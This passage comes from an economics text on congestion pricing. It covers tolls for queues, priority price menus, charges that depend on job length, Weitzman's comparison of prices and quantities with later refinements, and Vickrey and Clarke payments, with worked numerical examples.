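The total net benefit per unit of time is $\lambda(4 - W)$. It is largest where $4 = 1/(1-\lambda)^2$, which gives an arrival rate of 0.5. The average time $W$ is then 2, and the net benefit is $0.5 \times (4 - 2) = 1$. A toll of 2 produces this arrival rate, because the average time and the toll then add up to 4, the benefit of joining.

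The toll of 2 is also exactly the delay that one arrival causes. An increase in the arrival rate lengthens every other customer's time, so the marginal external cost is

$$\lambda \frac{dW}{d\lambda} = \frac{\lambda}{(1-\lambda)^2} = \frac{0.5}{0.25} = 2 .$$

Haviv (2013), in *Regulating Arrivals to a Queue When Customers Know their Demand*, gives a more intuitive argument. A newcomer who agrees to stand by, taking service only when nobody else is present and stepping aside whenever someone arrives, delays nobody. Because customers are alike, changing their order doesn't change the total time they all spend, so the stand-by customer's own time must equal the total time that any newcomer adds. This time averages $1/(1-\lambda)^2$, or 4 units at the best arrival rate. An ordinary newcomer spends 2 of those units and imposes the other 2 on people behind. When the server is busy 90 per cent of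 the time, an ordinary newcomer spends 10 units and imposes 90 on people behind.

As in the two-road example, the customers gain nothing from the toll. They arrive at a rate of 0.5 and pay 2 each, so the receipts of 1 equal the entire net benefit. Knight's point also applies here. An owner who wants customers to arrive at rate $\lambda$ can charge at most $4 - W$, and the revenue $\lambda(4 - W)$ is what the planner maximises. This works because all customers are alike and none can see the queue.

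### A queue that arrivals can see

In Naor (1969), *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls*, each customer sees the line before deciding whether to join. Suppose the service is worth six average service times of waiting, and the other numbers stay the same. A customer who finds $i$ people ahead expects to spend $i + 1$ service times, and joins if that is at most 6. The line therefore never exceeds six people, including the one in service.

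This cut-off depends on what the service is worth, how fast the server works and what waiting costs, but not on how many more customers are about to arrive. Naor took that as a first sign that it couldn't be right for the group. A customer who joins at the back delays only those who come later.

To find the best limit, suppose customers arrive at rate 0.5 and join only while fewer than $n$ people are present. In the long run, the chance of finding $i$ people present is proportional to $0.5^i$. With a limit of three, the chances of finding 0, 1, 2 or 3 people are 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15. The server then handles an average of 7/15 of a customer per unit of time, worth 2.8, and the average of 11/15 of a customer present costs 0.73, which leaves 2.07. The table gives the same calculation for other limits and for a much busier server.

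| Longest line allowed | Net benefit, arrival rate 0.5 | Net benefit, arrival rate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 2.00 | **3.71** |
| 3 | **2.07** | 3.33 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 2.65 |
| 5 | 2.05 | 1.81 |
| 6 | 2.03 | 0.90 |

The best limit at the lower arrival rate is three, which matches the value of 3.935 in Naor's table, rounded down. But a limit of three instead of six raises the net benefit by less than 2 per cent, because the line rarely reaches six at that rate. At an arrival rate of 2, customers arrive twice as fast as the server can handle them. Self-interested customers still form lines of six, which wastes three-quarters of the possible benefit.

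A rule Refael Hassin invented in 1985 helps explain why the queue should hold at most three people. The operator charges no toll, puts every newcomer at the front of the line, interrupting whoever is in service, and lets people leave when they like. The person at the back then delays nobody, so whether that person stays or leaves, the choice that is best for them is also best for the group. With arrivals at 0.5, someone in third place who plans to leave if pushed back to fourth has an 8/15 chance of getting served, worth 3.2, and expects to wait 2.27, so staying is worthwhile. Someone in fourth place who plans to leave at fifth has a 16/31 chance, worth 3.10, and expects to wait 3.16, so this person leaves. Hassin and Haviv note that the rule encourages people to walk out and come back as new arrivals. Putting newcomers second to last instead weakens that temptation, but then the second-to-last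 person might pay the last one to stay.

A toll is easier to run. The third person in line must still want to join after paying, and the fourth must not. The third expects to spend 3 and keeps $6 - 3 - \theta$ after a toll of $\theta$, while the fourth keeps $6 - 4 - \theta$. Any toll above 2 and up to 3 therefore works (Naor assumes that a customer who is indifferent joins). In general, with service worth $R$, waiting cost $C$, service rate $\mu$ and a best limit of $n$, the range is

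$$R - \frac{C(n+1)}{\mu} < \theta \le R - \frac{Cn}{\mu}.$$

The range arises because people join or stay away in whole numbers, as with the four users of the shared machine.

Knight's argument fails here because an owner who must charge everyone the same price doesn't collect the total benefit as revenue. The owner does best with a toll of 4, which limits the line to two people and earns 1.71 per unit of time, while a toll of 3 earns only 1.40. Customers who find the server free would have paid up to 5, so they keep part of the benefit. Hassin and Haviv cite a result by Hong Chen and Murray Frank that revenue equals the total benefit again if the price can change with the length of the line. The owner would then charge 5 when the server is free, 4 when one person is ahead and 3 when two are, and would turn away anyone who finds three people ahead.

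### Customers with different private values

So far everyone has valued the service equally. Now suppose one customer per unit of time considers joining a queue that nobody can see, and that their private values spread evenly between 0 and 8. If the people with the highest values join at rate $\lambda$, the last one to join has a value of $8(1 - \lambda)$. At the best arrival rate this equals the total time that one more customer adds:

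$$8(1 - \lambda) = \frac{1}{(1-\lambda)^2}.$$

The solution is again $\lambda = 0.5$, with a toll of 2. Only customers who value the service at more than 4 join and pay, and the operator does not learn anyone's value. The net benefit is 2, compared with 1.67 without a toll. Unlike identical customers, they keep some of the gain, because most of them value the service at well above 4.

But the operator had to know the distribution of values to set the toll at 2. If values ranged from 0 to 27, the best arrival rate would be 2/3 and the right toll 6. That toll would give a net benefit of 10, compared with 9.48 for a toll of 2 and 8.80 for free entry. Hassin, Nowik and Shaki (2018), in *On the price of anarchy in a single server queue*, found the same asymmetry in a model where customers travel different distances to a server. When the server is free, a customer needs to know only his or her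 own benefit and cost, but the best cut-off for the group depends on the whole distribution.

When customers' values differ, a profit-seeking owner also admits fewer people than a planner would, even when nobody can see the queue. With values between 0 and 8, the owner would charge about 3.65 and serve customers at a rate of 0.35. This happens because the owner, like the monopolist with the smoky factory, can attract one more customer only by lowering the price for everyone.

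There are ways to run the queue without knowing what the service is worth. The simplest is to count arrivals, work out the delay they cause and adjust the toll in small steps, as with the charge on smoke. Haviv describes a fee that Frank Kelly proposed in 1991, which makes this adjustment by itself. With the numbers used here, a customer who spent a total time $w$ in the system would pay

$$\frac{w^2}{2} - w .$$

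At any arrival rate, the average of this fee equals the delay that one arrival imposes on the others. If customers turn out to value the service more, more of them come, waits get longer and the average fee rises. The operator needs to know the service rate and the cost of waiting, but not the customers' values. A drawback is that customers who wait longest pay the most, which the operator might find hard to justify to them. Someone who waited 6 would owe 12, while someone who got through in 1 would be paid 0.5.

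Hassin proposed an auction as another solution. Customers pay whatever they like without knowing what others paid, and whoever pays more goes first. In the earlier example, where every customer values the service at 4, equilibrium payments range from 0 to 3 and average 2, the same as the right toll. Customers also join at the right rate. A customer who pays nothing is always last and delays nobody, so joining benefits that customer only when it also benefits the group. In equilibrium, paying more is no better or worse than paying nothing, so the same is true of customers who pay more. The result still holds when customers' values differ. It fails when their jobs have different average lengths, because the best order would then put short jobs first and the payments don't depend on length.

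### A menu of priorities

How much people lose by waiting can be private too, and free entry may then admit the wrong people. Suppose one group values the service at 4 and loses 1 per unit of time, while another values it at 16 and loses 5, and each group could fill the queue by itself. The first group joins until the average time reaches 4. At that point, members of the second group would each lose 20 for a service worth 16, so they stay away. Serving only the second group would be best, with a net benefit of about 3.1 per unit of time, whereas free entry yields no net benefit. A toll of about 7 keeps the first group out.

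When both groups should use the server, the operator can improve on a single line by letting impatient customers go first. But if priority were free, everyone would claim to be impatient. Mendelson and Whang (1990), in *Optimal Incentive-Compatible Priority Pricing for the M/M/1 Queue*, worked out a menu of prices that solves this problem. The price of each priority level equals the delay that a customer at that level imposes on all the others, valued at the others' waiting costs.

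Suppose that at the best arrival rates, impatient and patient customers each arrive at rate 0.25. Impatient customers lose 5 per unit of time they wait, and patient ones lose 2. In a single line, both would wait 1 on average before service. If impatient customers have priority but cannot interrupt a service in progress, they wait 2/3 on average and patient customers wait 4/3. The average wait across all customers is still 1, but the total cost of waiting falls from 1.75 to 1.5 per unit of time.

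The rule gives a price of 6.33 for priority and 4.33 for an ordinary place. The table shows each customer's price plus the cost of waiting before service.

| | Priority place | Ordinary place |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient customer | 6.33 + 3.33 = **9.67** | 4.33 + 6.67 = 11.00 |
| Patient customer | 6.33 + 1.33 = 7.67 | 4.33 + 2.67 = **7.00** |

The difference between the two prices leads each customer to pick the right place without having to prove how impatient they are. A customer who moves from an ordinary place to a priority one waits 2/3 less. The server works no faster, so the others together wait 2/3 more. Two-thirds of that extra waiting falls on patient customers, whom the newcomer overtakes, and the remaining third falls on impatient ones, who can no longer overtake the newcomer. The extra waiting therefore costs the others an average of 3 per unit of time, or $3 \times 2/3 = 2$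 in total, which is the difference between the two prices. Paying 3 per unit of time saved is worthwhile for an impatient customer, who values that time at 5, but not for a patient one, who values it at 2.

With more than two groups, the same argument shows that nobody wants to move up or down one level. Mendelson and Whang proved that a customer who doesn't gain by moving one level can't gain by moving several. The prices also lead the right people to join. People in the same group can value the service differently, and those who value it at less than the full cost of their best option stay away.

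To set the menu, the operator must still know each group's waiting cost and how many of its members would come at each price, but not which group a particular customer belongs to. The fixed prices also work only if all jobs have the same average length. When the groups' average lengths differ, Mendelson and Whang replace each fixed price with a payment of $A_i t + B t^2$, where $t$ is the time the service actually takes, $A_i$ depends on the group the customer claims to belong to, and $B$ is the same for everyone.

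An operator who wants revenue would choose a different menu. Maglaras, Yao and Zeevi (2013), in *Optimal Price and Delay Differentiation in Queueing Systems*, show that the operator may deliberately add delay to the cheaper classes to make the expensive class worth buying. They also found that a large system with many servers needs hardly any differentiation to serve the general good, because a single class comes close to the best result. Priority prices matter most when there are only one or a few servers. Where an operator can't charge money, as with a computer shared inside one organisation, it can charge credits for priority instead.

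### Jobs of known length

A flat toll charges a two-minute job as much as a two-hour one, though the longer job holds up far more people. Moshe Haviv and Ya'acov Ritov calculated in 1998 how much waiting a job of length $s$ causes in a queue that serves people in order of arrival. Jacobovic (2021), in *Regulation of a single-server queue*, gives their formula. If customers arrive at rate $\lambda$ and their jobs have random length $S$, the expected harm is

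$$s\,\frac{\lambda^2\, \mathbb{E}[S^2]}{2(1 - \lambda \mathbb{E}[S])^2} + s^2\,\frac{\lambda}{2(1 - \lambda \mathbb{E}[S])},$$

multiplied by the cost of waiting. With an arrival rate of 0.5 and exponential service of average length 1, as in the first queue, $\mathbb{E}[S] = 1$ and $\mathbb{E}[S^2] = 2$, and the charge becomes

$$s + \frac{s^2}{2}.$$

The charge is 0.625 for a job of length 1/2, 1.5 for one of length 1 and 12 for one of length 4. The average over all jobs is 2, so the flat toll of 2 is right on average, but it overcharges most customers and gives nobody a reason to keep a job short.

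The two terms have separate causes. A new job adds $s$ to the server's unfinished work. With these numbers, a newcomer finds an average of 1 unit of unfinished work, and an average of one more customer arrives before the server would have gone idle without the new job. Each such customer waits $s$ longer, which gives the first term. After that, the server works through the extra work during what would have been idle time, and later arrivals wait for whatever remains of it. A longer job delays more of these later arrivals and delays each of them for longer, which is why the second term contains the square of $s$. Jacobovic and Mandjes (2022), in *Externalities in queues as stochastic processes*, proved that the harm rises faster than the length of the job in every random run of the queue, not just on average.

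The charge also depends on how much the lengths of other people's jobs vary. If every other job had length 1, $\mathbb{E}[S^2]$ would fall from 2 to 1 and the charge would be $s/2 + s^2/2$. The charge for a job of length 1 would then be 1 instead of 1.5, because jobs of equal length leave a smaller backlog for the new job to add to.

Jacobovic applies the same charge to people who decide how long to stay as they go along, such as a driver in a parking space or a couple on a first date in a café. The planner knows how customers' preferences vary but never observes an individual's. Each customer stays until another minute is worth less than the charge for it. The formula above gives the best charge that depends only on time, using the arrival rate and the lengths of stay that result from that charge.

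A charge that also took account of the queue could do better. A customer who stays longer while nobody is waiting should pay nothing for the extra time, but a charge based on time alone bills them the same as someone who stays just as long with ten people waiting. Jacobovic gives two reasons for charging by time alone anyway. Counting the people in line may be too difficult or expensive, and customers may refuse to pay extra because a crowd arrived just after their own service began.

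## One posted charge when values are random

A charge of 4 kept the right two people on the shared machine on a day when the four jobs were worth 18, 14, 10 and 6. But the operator posts the charge in advance, and the next day's jobs will have other values.

Suppose that one morning four people have jobs worth 18, 16, 15 and 6, and each user still costs every other user 4 in delay. The first two people together produce a net total of 34 − 8 = 26, and adding the third would reduce it to 49 − 24 = 25. The third person would have 15 − 8 = 7 left after the delay, so the charge must be at least 7 to keep them away. On another morning the jobs are worth 18, 9, 2 and 1. The first two should again share the machine, because together they produce 27 − 8 = 19 and the first alone produces 18. But the second person has only 9 − 4 = 5 left after the delay, so the charge can be at most 5.

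No charge is right on both mornings. If the operator posts 4 or 5, a third user comes on the first morning and the net total is 1 too low. If it posts 7, the second user stays away on the other morning and the net total is also 1 too low. A charge of 6 causes both errors, one on each morning.

### A charge that follows the load

On the first morning the operator needs to keep out a person who would harm two others, and on the second it needs to let in a person who harms only one. It could do both by charging each user 4 for every other user present, which requires knowing only how many people are on the machine, and the operator can see that. On the first morning the third person would then get 15 − 8 − 8 = −1 and stay away. On the second, the second person would get 9 − 4 − 4 = 1 and come.

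On the original day, with Ann and Ben on the machine, Ben keeps 14 − 4 − 4 = 6, and Cara would get 10 − 8 − 8 = −6 by joining. Nobody wants to change what they are doing, so the best pair is an equilibrium. But if Cara gets there before Ben, she keeps 10 − 4 − 4 = 2 and stays. Ben would then get 14 − 8 − 8 = −2 by joining, so he goes home. Ann and Cara are therefore also an equilibrium, with a net total of 20 instead of 24.

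The charge makes each person's gain from joining equal to the group's gain, because each person bears their own delay and pays for the delay they cause others. An outcome is therefore stable whenever no single arrival or departure would raise the group's total. Replacing Cara with Ben would raise it, but that takes two moves at once, and neither raises the total on its own. The fixed charge of 4 avoids this problem on this particular day, because Ben would come even with Ann and Cara there, and Cara would then leave. From bids, the operator would learn that Ben's job is worth more than Cara's, which it cannot learn from a head count.

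Computer scientists usually measure how bad this can get on road networks by the price of anarchy, which is the total travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total, in the least favourable network of a given kind. Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, calculated it for a finite number of drivers on roads whose travel time rises linearly with traffic. Without tolls the ratio is 2.50. A toll that always equals the marginal external cost raises it to 3.00, even though the best allocation is then always one of the equilibria. Tolls designed for the worst case, using only each road's own data, lower the ratio to about 2.01, and the best tolls that do not vary with traffic lower it to 2.15.

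These are worst cases, and they arise when users are large enough to matter individually. If traffic is a continuous flow, as in Pigou's two-road example, the marginal-cost toll always produces the best outcome. With a finite number of drivers on a fixed network, the toll's outcome approaches the best one as that number grows. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, add that the worst equilibria are fragile. In a network that reaches the worst ratio, every driver is indifferent between their current route and their route in the best allocation, so a small push could move them. Where drivers strongly prefer their current routes, the outcome can't be so bad. The example of Ann and Cara fits this pattern. Cara would lose 2 by leaving and Ben would lose 2 by coming, so the pair is fairly stable, and it wastes only a sixth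 of the possible total.

### A fixed charge against a fixed quantity

With many small users the wrong-pair problem fades, but their values are still random. The classic treatment is Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A regulator must choose between posting a charge and fixing the total before users learn their true values, and must keep to that choice for a while. The users then act on those values. Weitzman wrote about goods such as clean air, which firms supply at an uncertain cost. *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments* (Adar and Griffin, 1976) makes the same comparison for pollution taxes and standards.

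Take a factory whose marginal benefit from $x$ units of smoke is $a + \theta - bx$, where $\theta$ is random with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and let the marginal damage be $cx$. The efficient amount is where the two are equal:

$$x^*(\theta) = \frac{a + \theta}{b + c}.$$

Each unit of error away from the efficient amount widens the gap between marginal benefit and marginal damage by $b + c$, so an error of $e$ reduces net benefit by $\tfrac{1}{2}(b+c)e^2$.

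The best fixed quantity is the average efficient amount, $a/(b+c)$. It misses by $\theta/(b+c)$, so the expected loss is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2(b+c)}.$$

The best fixed charge is the marginal damage at that same average amount, $p = ca/(b+c)$. The factory emits until $a + \theta - bx = p$, which gives $x = a/(b+c) + \theta/b$. This misses the efficient amount by

$$\frac{\theta}{b} - \frac{\theta}{b+c} = \frac{c\,\theta}{b(b+c)},$$

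so the expected loss is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 c^2}{2b^2(b+c)}.$$

Any other quantity or charge would add a constant error to the random one. Subtracting the second loss from the first gives the advantage of the charge:

$$\frac{\sigma^2 (b - c)}{2b^2}.$$

The charge is better when marginal benefit falls more steeply than marginal damage rises, and the quantity is better in the opposite case. For example, let $a = 12$ and $b = 2$, and let $\theta$ be 2 or −2 with equal probability, so that $\sigma^2 = 4$. The best charge is 4 when $c = 1$ and 8 when $c = 4$.

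| | $c = 1$ | $c = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient smoke ($\theta = 2$; $\theta = -2$) | 4.67; 3.33 | 2.33; 1.67 |
| Smoke under the best fixed quantity | 4; 4 | 2; 2 |
| Smoke under the best fixed charge | 5; 3 | 3; 1 |
| Expected loss, fixed quantity | 0.67 | **0.33** |
| Expected loss, fixed charge | **0.17** | 1.33 |

A fixed quantity doesn't respond to the factory's circumstances. Under a fixed charge the factory responds too much, because the price it pays per unit stays the same as the damage rises. With $c = 1$ the overreaction is small, and the charge does better than the fixed quantity by 0.5. With $c = 4$ the factory's quantity varies between 1 and 3 when it should vary only between 1.67 and 2.33, and the fixed quantity does better by 1. The efficient outcome is then worth 12.33 on average, and the charge loses about 11 per cent of that.

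When marginal damage is constant, $c$ is zero and the charge loses nothing. Suppose every job on a machine uses up 5 worth of shared paper and causes no delay. With a charge of 5, people run a job exactly when it is worth more than 5 to them, which is what a planner who knew everything would want. The operator doesn't need to know the distribution of values or how many people will turn up. In the smoke example with $b = 2$ and $\sigma^2 = 4$, a fixed quantity would lose 1.

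Weitzman was nevertheless more sympathetic to fixed quantities than most economists. The advantage of the charge has $b^2$ in its denominator, so when the factory's marginal benefit is nearly flat, a small error in the charge can produce far too much smoke or far too little. If $b$ is 1 instead of 2 in the right-hand column, the advantage of the fixed quantity grows from 1 to 6. Weitzman's example was an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering airlines to supply them would be wasteful, because costs differ between airlines, but offering a price for flights might bring in too few planes for the rescue. Pollution can also have thresholds, such as the level at which a river becomes unfit for swimming.

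### What the formula leaves out

Uncertainty about the damage does not appear in the formula because, as Adar and Griffin explain, the factory responds only to its own costs and the charge. A surprise in the damage does not change what it does. After such a surprise, a charge and a quantity limit that aim at the same amount of smoke therefore miss the best amount by the same margin.

This stops being true when damage and benefit rise and fall together. If a heatwave makes electricity more valuable and also makes exhaust fumes more dangerous, a power station facing a fixed charge pollutes more on the days when its fumes do the most harm. In the notation above, a covariance $\kappa$ between the two shocks lowers the advantage of the charge by $\kappa/b$. With $b = 2$ and $c = 1$, a covariance of more than 1 makes the quantity better.

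The number of polluters matters as well. Replace the single factory by $n$ workshops that together respond to price as it did, each with its own independent shock. Weitzman's result for this case is that a charge beats a separate limit for each workshop by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2b} - \frac{c\,\sigma^2}{2nb^2}.$$

With $b = 2$, $c = 4$ and $\sigma^2 = 4$, the charge's advantage over the limit is $1 - 2/n$. The limit is better by 1 with one workshop, the instruments do equally well with two, and the charge is better by 0.5 with four. Under a charge, workshops with more valuable uses on the day emit more, and their fluctuations partly cancel in the total. Tradable permits allocate emissions among the workshops equally well. Weitzman pointed out that trading turns the workshops back into a single polluter, so the original choice between a charge and a limit remains. With independent shocks, permits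 are still better than the charge when $c = 4$, but only by $1/n$.

In the derivation, the shock moves the factory's marginal benefit up or down by the same amount at every level of smoke. Adar and Griffin thought that a shock that scales marginal benefit, for example by making all cleaning 20 per cent more expensive, could be just as realistic. With such a shock, the choice between charge and quantity depends on the shock's whole distribution, not only its variance. Weitzman also found that uncertainty about how strongly the factory responds to a price favours the quantity.

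### Licences with a price above and below

Weitzman admitted that there was "no good a priori reason" to consider only one price or one quantity, but defended the restriction by saying that both are simple. Kaplow and Shavell's schedule of rising rates would reduce the loss in both columns of the table to zero, but it suits a single polluter. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information*, show that when several firms face the same rising schedule, large firms pay more for their last unit than small ones do, so the industry's cleanup costs more than it needs to. They calculate that the best common schedule is steeper when the regulator is more uncertain about the costs that all firms share, and flatter when the firms are visibly different.

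Marc Roberts and Michael Spence proposed a way round this in 1976, as Kennedy and colleagues describe. The regulator issues a fixed number of licences that firms can trade. A firm that emits more than its licences allow pays a penalty on each extra unit, and a firm with licences to spare collects a smaller subsidy on each one it leaves unused. The price of a licence therefore can't rise above the penalty or fall below the subsidy. Every firm faces the same licence price, so they all clean up to the same marginal cost.

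Suppose that in the case $c = 4$, where the fixed quantity was better than the charge, the regulator issues licences for 2 units, with a penalty of 9.33 for each unit above that and a subsidy of 6.67 for each unit below it. When $\theta = 2$, the marginal benefit at 2 units is 14 − 4 = 10, so the factory exceeds its licences and pays the penalty until the marginal benefit falls to 9.33, at 2.33 units. When $\theta = -2$, the marginal benefit at 2 units is 6, so the factory cuts back to 1.67 units and collects the subsidy. Both amounts are efficient. If $\theta$ were 0, the factory would use exactly its 2 licences, which is also efficient.

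With more possible shocks, two prices can only approximate the best outcome. Roberts and Spence therefore extended the scheme to many types of licence, whose prices rise in steps that follow marginal damage. As the number of types grows, the scheme approaches full efficiency and becomes essentially the same as Collinge and Oates's numbered permits. The two-price version is hard to set because licences may trade at the penalty, at the subsidy or somewhere in between, and the regulator must know how costs are distributed in each case to choose the best numbers. Other schemes try to get polluters to report those costs.

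### Pollution that accumulates

Greenhouse gases do harm through the stock that builds up over decades, and this changes the size of $c$. Suppose the stock equals a hundred years of emissions and marginal damage is proportional to it. A year's emissions then raise marginal damage by only 1 per cent. Marginal damage is therefore nearly constant over the range that one year's policy can affect, which is close to the case in which a charge loses nothing.

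Newell and Pizer (1998), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, compared a charge with a fixed quantity in a model with several periods. The ranking still depends on the slopes, after adjusting for how fast the stock decays, the discount rate, the growth of damages and how much cost shocks persist from year to year. For climate change, they found that a charge yields several times the expected net benefit of a fixed quantity.

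They also showed that the choice of instrument depends on the size of the cut. A fixed quantity is justified only if marginal damage rises steeply over one year's emissions. The accumulated stock is many times larger than that, so marginal damage rising so steeply would already be high enough to justify stopping almost all emissions. A government that wants only a modest cut is therefore implicitly assuming that marginal damage is flat, and should prefer a charge. Newell and Pizer found that a charge is better for cuts below roughly 40 per cent, unless the stock is less than twenty times the annual flow or benefits and costs diverge by more than 10 per cent a year. The Kyoto Protocol, which used quantities, asked for cuts equal to about 5 per cent of forecast global emissions.

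Pizer (1997), in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, had earlier simulated the world economy and estimated a gain of $337 billion from the best tax on greenhouse gases, against $69 billion from the best permit system. A hybrid in the spirit of Roberts and Spence, in which firms could buy extra permits at a fixed trigger price, did slightly better than the tax. Even with too strict a target and a high trigger price, the hybrid did much better than permits alone with the same target. It also let governments decide who received the valuable permits.

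This became the standard argument for carbon taxes. Karp and Traeger (2024), in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, accept that the damage curve is very flat but argue that the slopes don't settle the matter when the shocks come from technology. A cheaper way of cutting emissions discovered this year will still be available next year. It lowers future emissions as well as present costs, which can change how much harm a ton emitted today will eventually do. Cost and damage then move together, which Weitzman's basic formula excludes, and Karp and Traeger derive a different criterion for ranking the two policies.

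### Regulators who revise the policy

Weitzman's model assumes that the regulator sets the policy once, but real regulators revise their policies. Pizer and Prest (2016), in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, showed that revision can reverse his ranking of prices and quantities if firms may save permits for later or borrow them from future allotments.

Costs and damages are the same in each of two periods. The firms learn $\theta$ at the start. The government learns it too late to change the first period's policy but in time to set the second's. The example uses $b = 2$ and $c = 1$, for which the one-off comparison favoured the charge. With $\theta = 2$, the efficient quantity is 4.67 units in each period.

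Under a charge, the government sets a rate of 4 in the first period, and the factory emits 5 units. In the second period the government raises the charge to 4.67, and the factory emits the efficient amount. Under permits, the government issues 4 in the first period and announces that it will later issue whatever brings the two-period total to the efficient level. The factory can work out that it will receive 5.33 more. Because its costs are the same in both periods, it spreads the 9.33 permits evenly and emits 4.67 units in each. First-period emissions are therefore efficient even though the government knew nothing about $\theta$ when it began.

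In this model, permits always beat the charge by the loss that the charge causes in the first period, which is

$$\frac{\sigma_\eta^2 + (c/b)^2\sigma^2}{2(b+c)},$$

where $\sigma_\eta^2$ is the variance of a shock to the marginal damage. With no such shock and the numbers above, the advantage is 0.17. Uncertainty about damage now counts, because a permit price responds at once to news about what the government will do, while a tax rate stays where it is until somebody changes it.

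Pizer and Prest saw this happen in the American market for sulphur dioxide permits. Between 2004 and 2006 the government was considering stricter rules because of new evidence about health. The rules would not have applied before 2010, but expectations about them moved the current price of permits because firms could save permits for later. Firms paying a tax in 2004 would have had no reason to care about the rate in 2010.

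Later events were less encouraging for permits. The price fell from 2006, as the regulator reconsidered and opponents won in court. Firms respond to any expected change of policy, even one that comes from lobbying or a lawsuit and is unrelated to costs or harm. Pizer and Prest found that a tax is better if such political noise varies more than the true shocks to cost and damage. For climate change, they estimated the advantage of tradable permits at $175 million in one year and more than $2 billion if governments revise policy only every five years, but noted that political noise could make the advantage negative. That possibility isn't remote, since Australia abolished its carbon price in 2014 and New Jersey left a regional permit scheme in 2011.

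### Regulators who don't trust their probabilities

All these comparisons average over a known distribution of shocks. Brian Hill (2024), in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, argues that nobody has such a distribution for the cost of cutting carbon emissions, and judges each policy by its worst expected result over all the distributions that the evidence allows. If the evidence gives no probabilities, the best permit total is never worse than the best tax. It is strictly better if nothing specific is known about the slope of marginal costs, and Hill reads the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as describing that situation. If the evidence narrows down the probabilities without settling them, either policy can be better. These results depend on judging policies by their worst case, and a government willing to act on its best guess about the probabilities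 would still follow Weitzman.

Worst-case reasoning doesn't always favour regulating quantities over prices. *Robust Procurement* (2025) finds that when a regulator is unsure of demand, the highest welfare it can guarantee is the same whether it regulates a seller's price or quantity. The choice then depends on which performs better under the model the regulator considers most plausible.

Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, also looks for the policy that does best in the worst case, but for a regulator who lacks different information. This regulator knows how demand varies from person to person and the average harm per unit, but not who does the harm. It therefore cannot compute Diamond's weighted average, which depends on how harm and demand are related. Kang lets the regulator use any schedule of prices and finds that the best one is a ceiling on each person's use, with no charge below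 it. A tax does worse because the heaviest users still consume the most, and in the worst case they do all the harm.

The result changes if the regulator knows that people with stronger demand tend to do less harm per unit. The best policy is then a uniform tax equal to the average harm, which the regulator can set without knowing anything else about demand. If every unit does the same harm, whoever uses it, no schedule improves on Pigou's charge.

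## Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments

In the shared machine example, no posted charge was right on both mornings, and people exaggerate what their jobs are worth when they pay nothing for their answers. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments give each person a reason to report honestly. Everyone reports a value, the operator picks the allocation with the highest total reported value, and each person pays the total loss that their presence causes the others.

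William Vickrey came to the rule through auctions, Edward Clarke through public goods and Theodore Groves through the management of large companies.

### Vickrey's second price

In an ordinary sealed-bid sale the winner pays their own bid, so bidders offer less than the object is worth to them. How much less depends on what they expect from their rivals. Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) works this out for bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With two bidders, each offers half of their value, and with ten, each offers nine-tenths. The person who values the object most still wins. But if the bidders' values come from different ranges, they lower their bids by different amounts, and the object can go to someone who values it less.

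Vickrey's remedy was to sell to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. Suppose the object is worth 10 to Ann. Her bid decides whether she wins, but not what she pays. If the best rival bid is 7, she wins at a price of 7 with any bid above 7, but if she bids 6 she misses a gain of 3. If the best rival bid is 12, she would win with a bid of 13 but lose 2. A bid of 10 is therefore at least as good as any other, whatever her rivals do. This also saves Ann the effort of studying them, which Vickrey considered a real benefit. The result is the same as in an ascending auction, where the bidding stops when the runner-up drops out.

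If the winner paid the third-highest bid instead, Ann would sometimes gain by bidding more than her value of 10. For example, if the two highest rival bids were 11 and 8, she could bid 12, win and pay 8.

The price is also an external cost, because Ann deprives the runner-up of something worth 7 by taking the object. *Generalized Vickrey Auctions* (MacKie-Mason and Varian, 1994) therefore describes the second price as the correct congestion price for crowding out the other bidder. According to *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* (Ausubel and Milgrom), economists largely ignored Vickrey's discovery for a decade.

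### Clarke's charge for changing the outcome

If people pay for a shared good, such as street lighting, in proportion to the benefit they report, they understate that benefit and leave others to pay. Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, proposed fixing each person's share of the cost in advance and charging extra to anyone whose report changes how much the group buys.

Suppose lighting costs 12 a unit, and Ann, Ben and Cara must each pay 4 of that. When there are $q$ units, a little more lighting is worth $10 - q$ per unit to Ann, $8 - q$ to Ben and $6 - q$ to Cara. Together they value it at $24 - 3q$, which equals the cost at 4 units. The table compares these 4 units with what the group would buy if one person accepted a price of 4 and reported nothing.

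| | Units bought without this person's report | Units bought | Share of the cost | Extra charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Cara | 5 | 4 | 16 | 1 |

Ann's report adds a fourth unit. It is worth 7 to Ben and Cara together and costs them 8, so Ann pays the 1 that they lose. Cara's report removes a fifth unit, which would have been worth 9 to Ann and Ben and cost them 8, so Cara also pays 1. Economists call Ann and Cara *pivotal* because their reports change the number of units. Ben's report doesn't, so he pays only his share of the cost.

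If Ann exaggerated her value to get a fifth unit, the unit would be worth 5.5 to her, but she would pay 7 more. Of that, 4 is her share of the cost and 3 is for what Ben and Cara would lose, so she does better by reporting honestly.

The group pays 50 for lighting that costs 48, leaving a surplus of 2. Clarke calculated that this surplus shrinks quickly as the group grows. Under simple assumptions about demand, it is at most 0.05 per cent of the cost when the group has more than ten people and their shares are about 10 per cent off.

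### Groves's general rule and its proof

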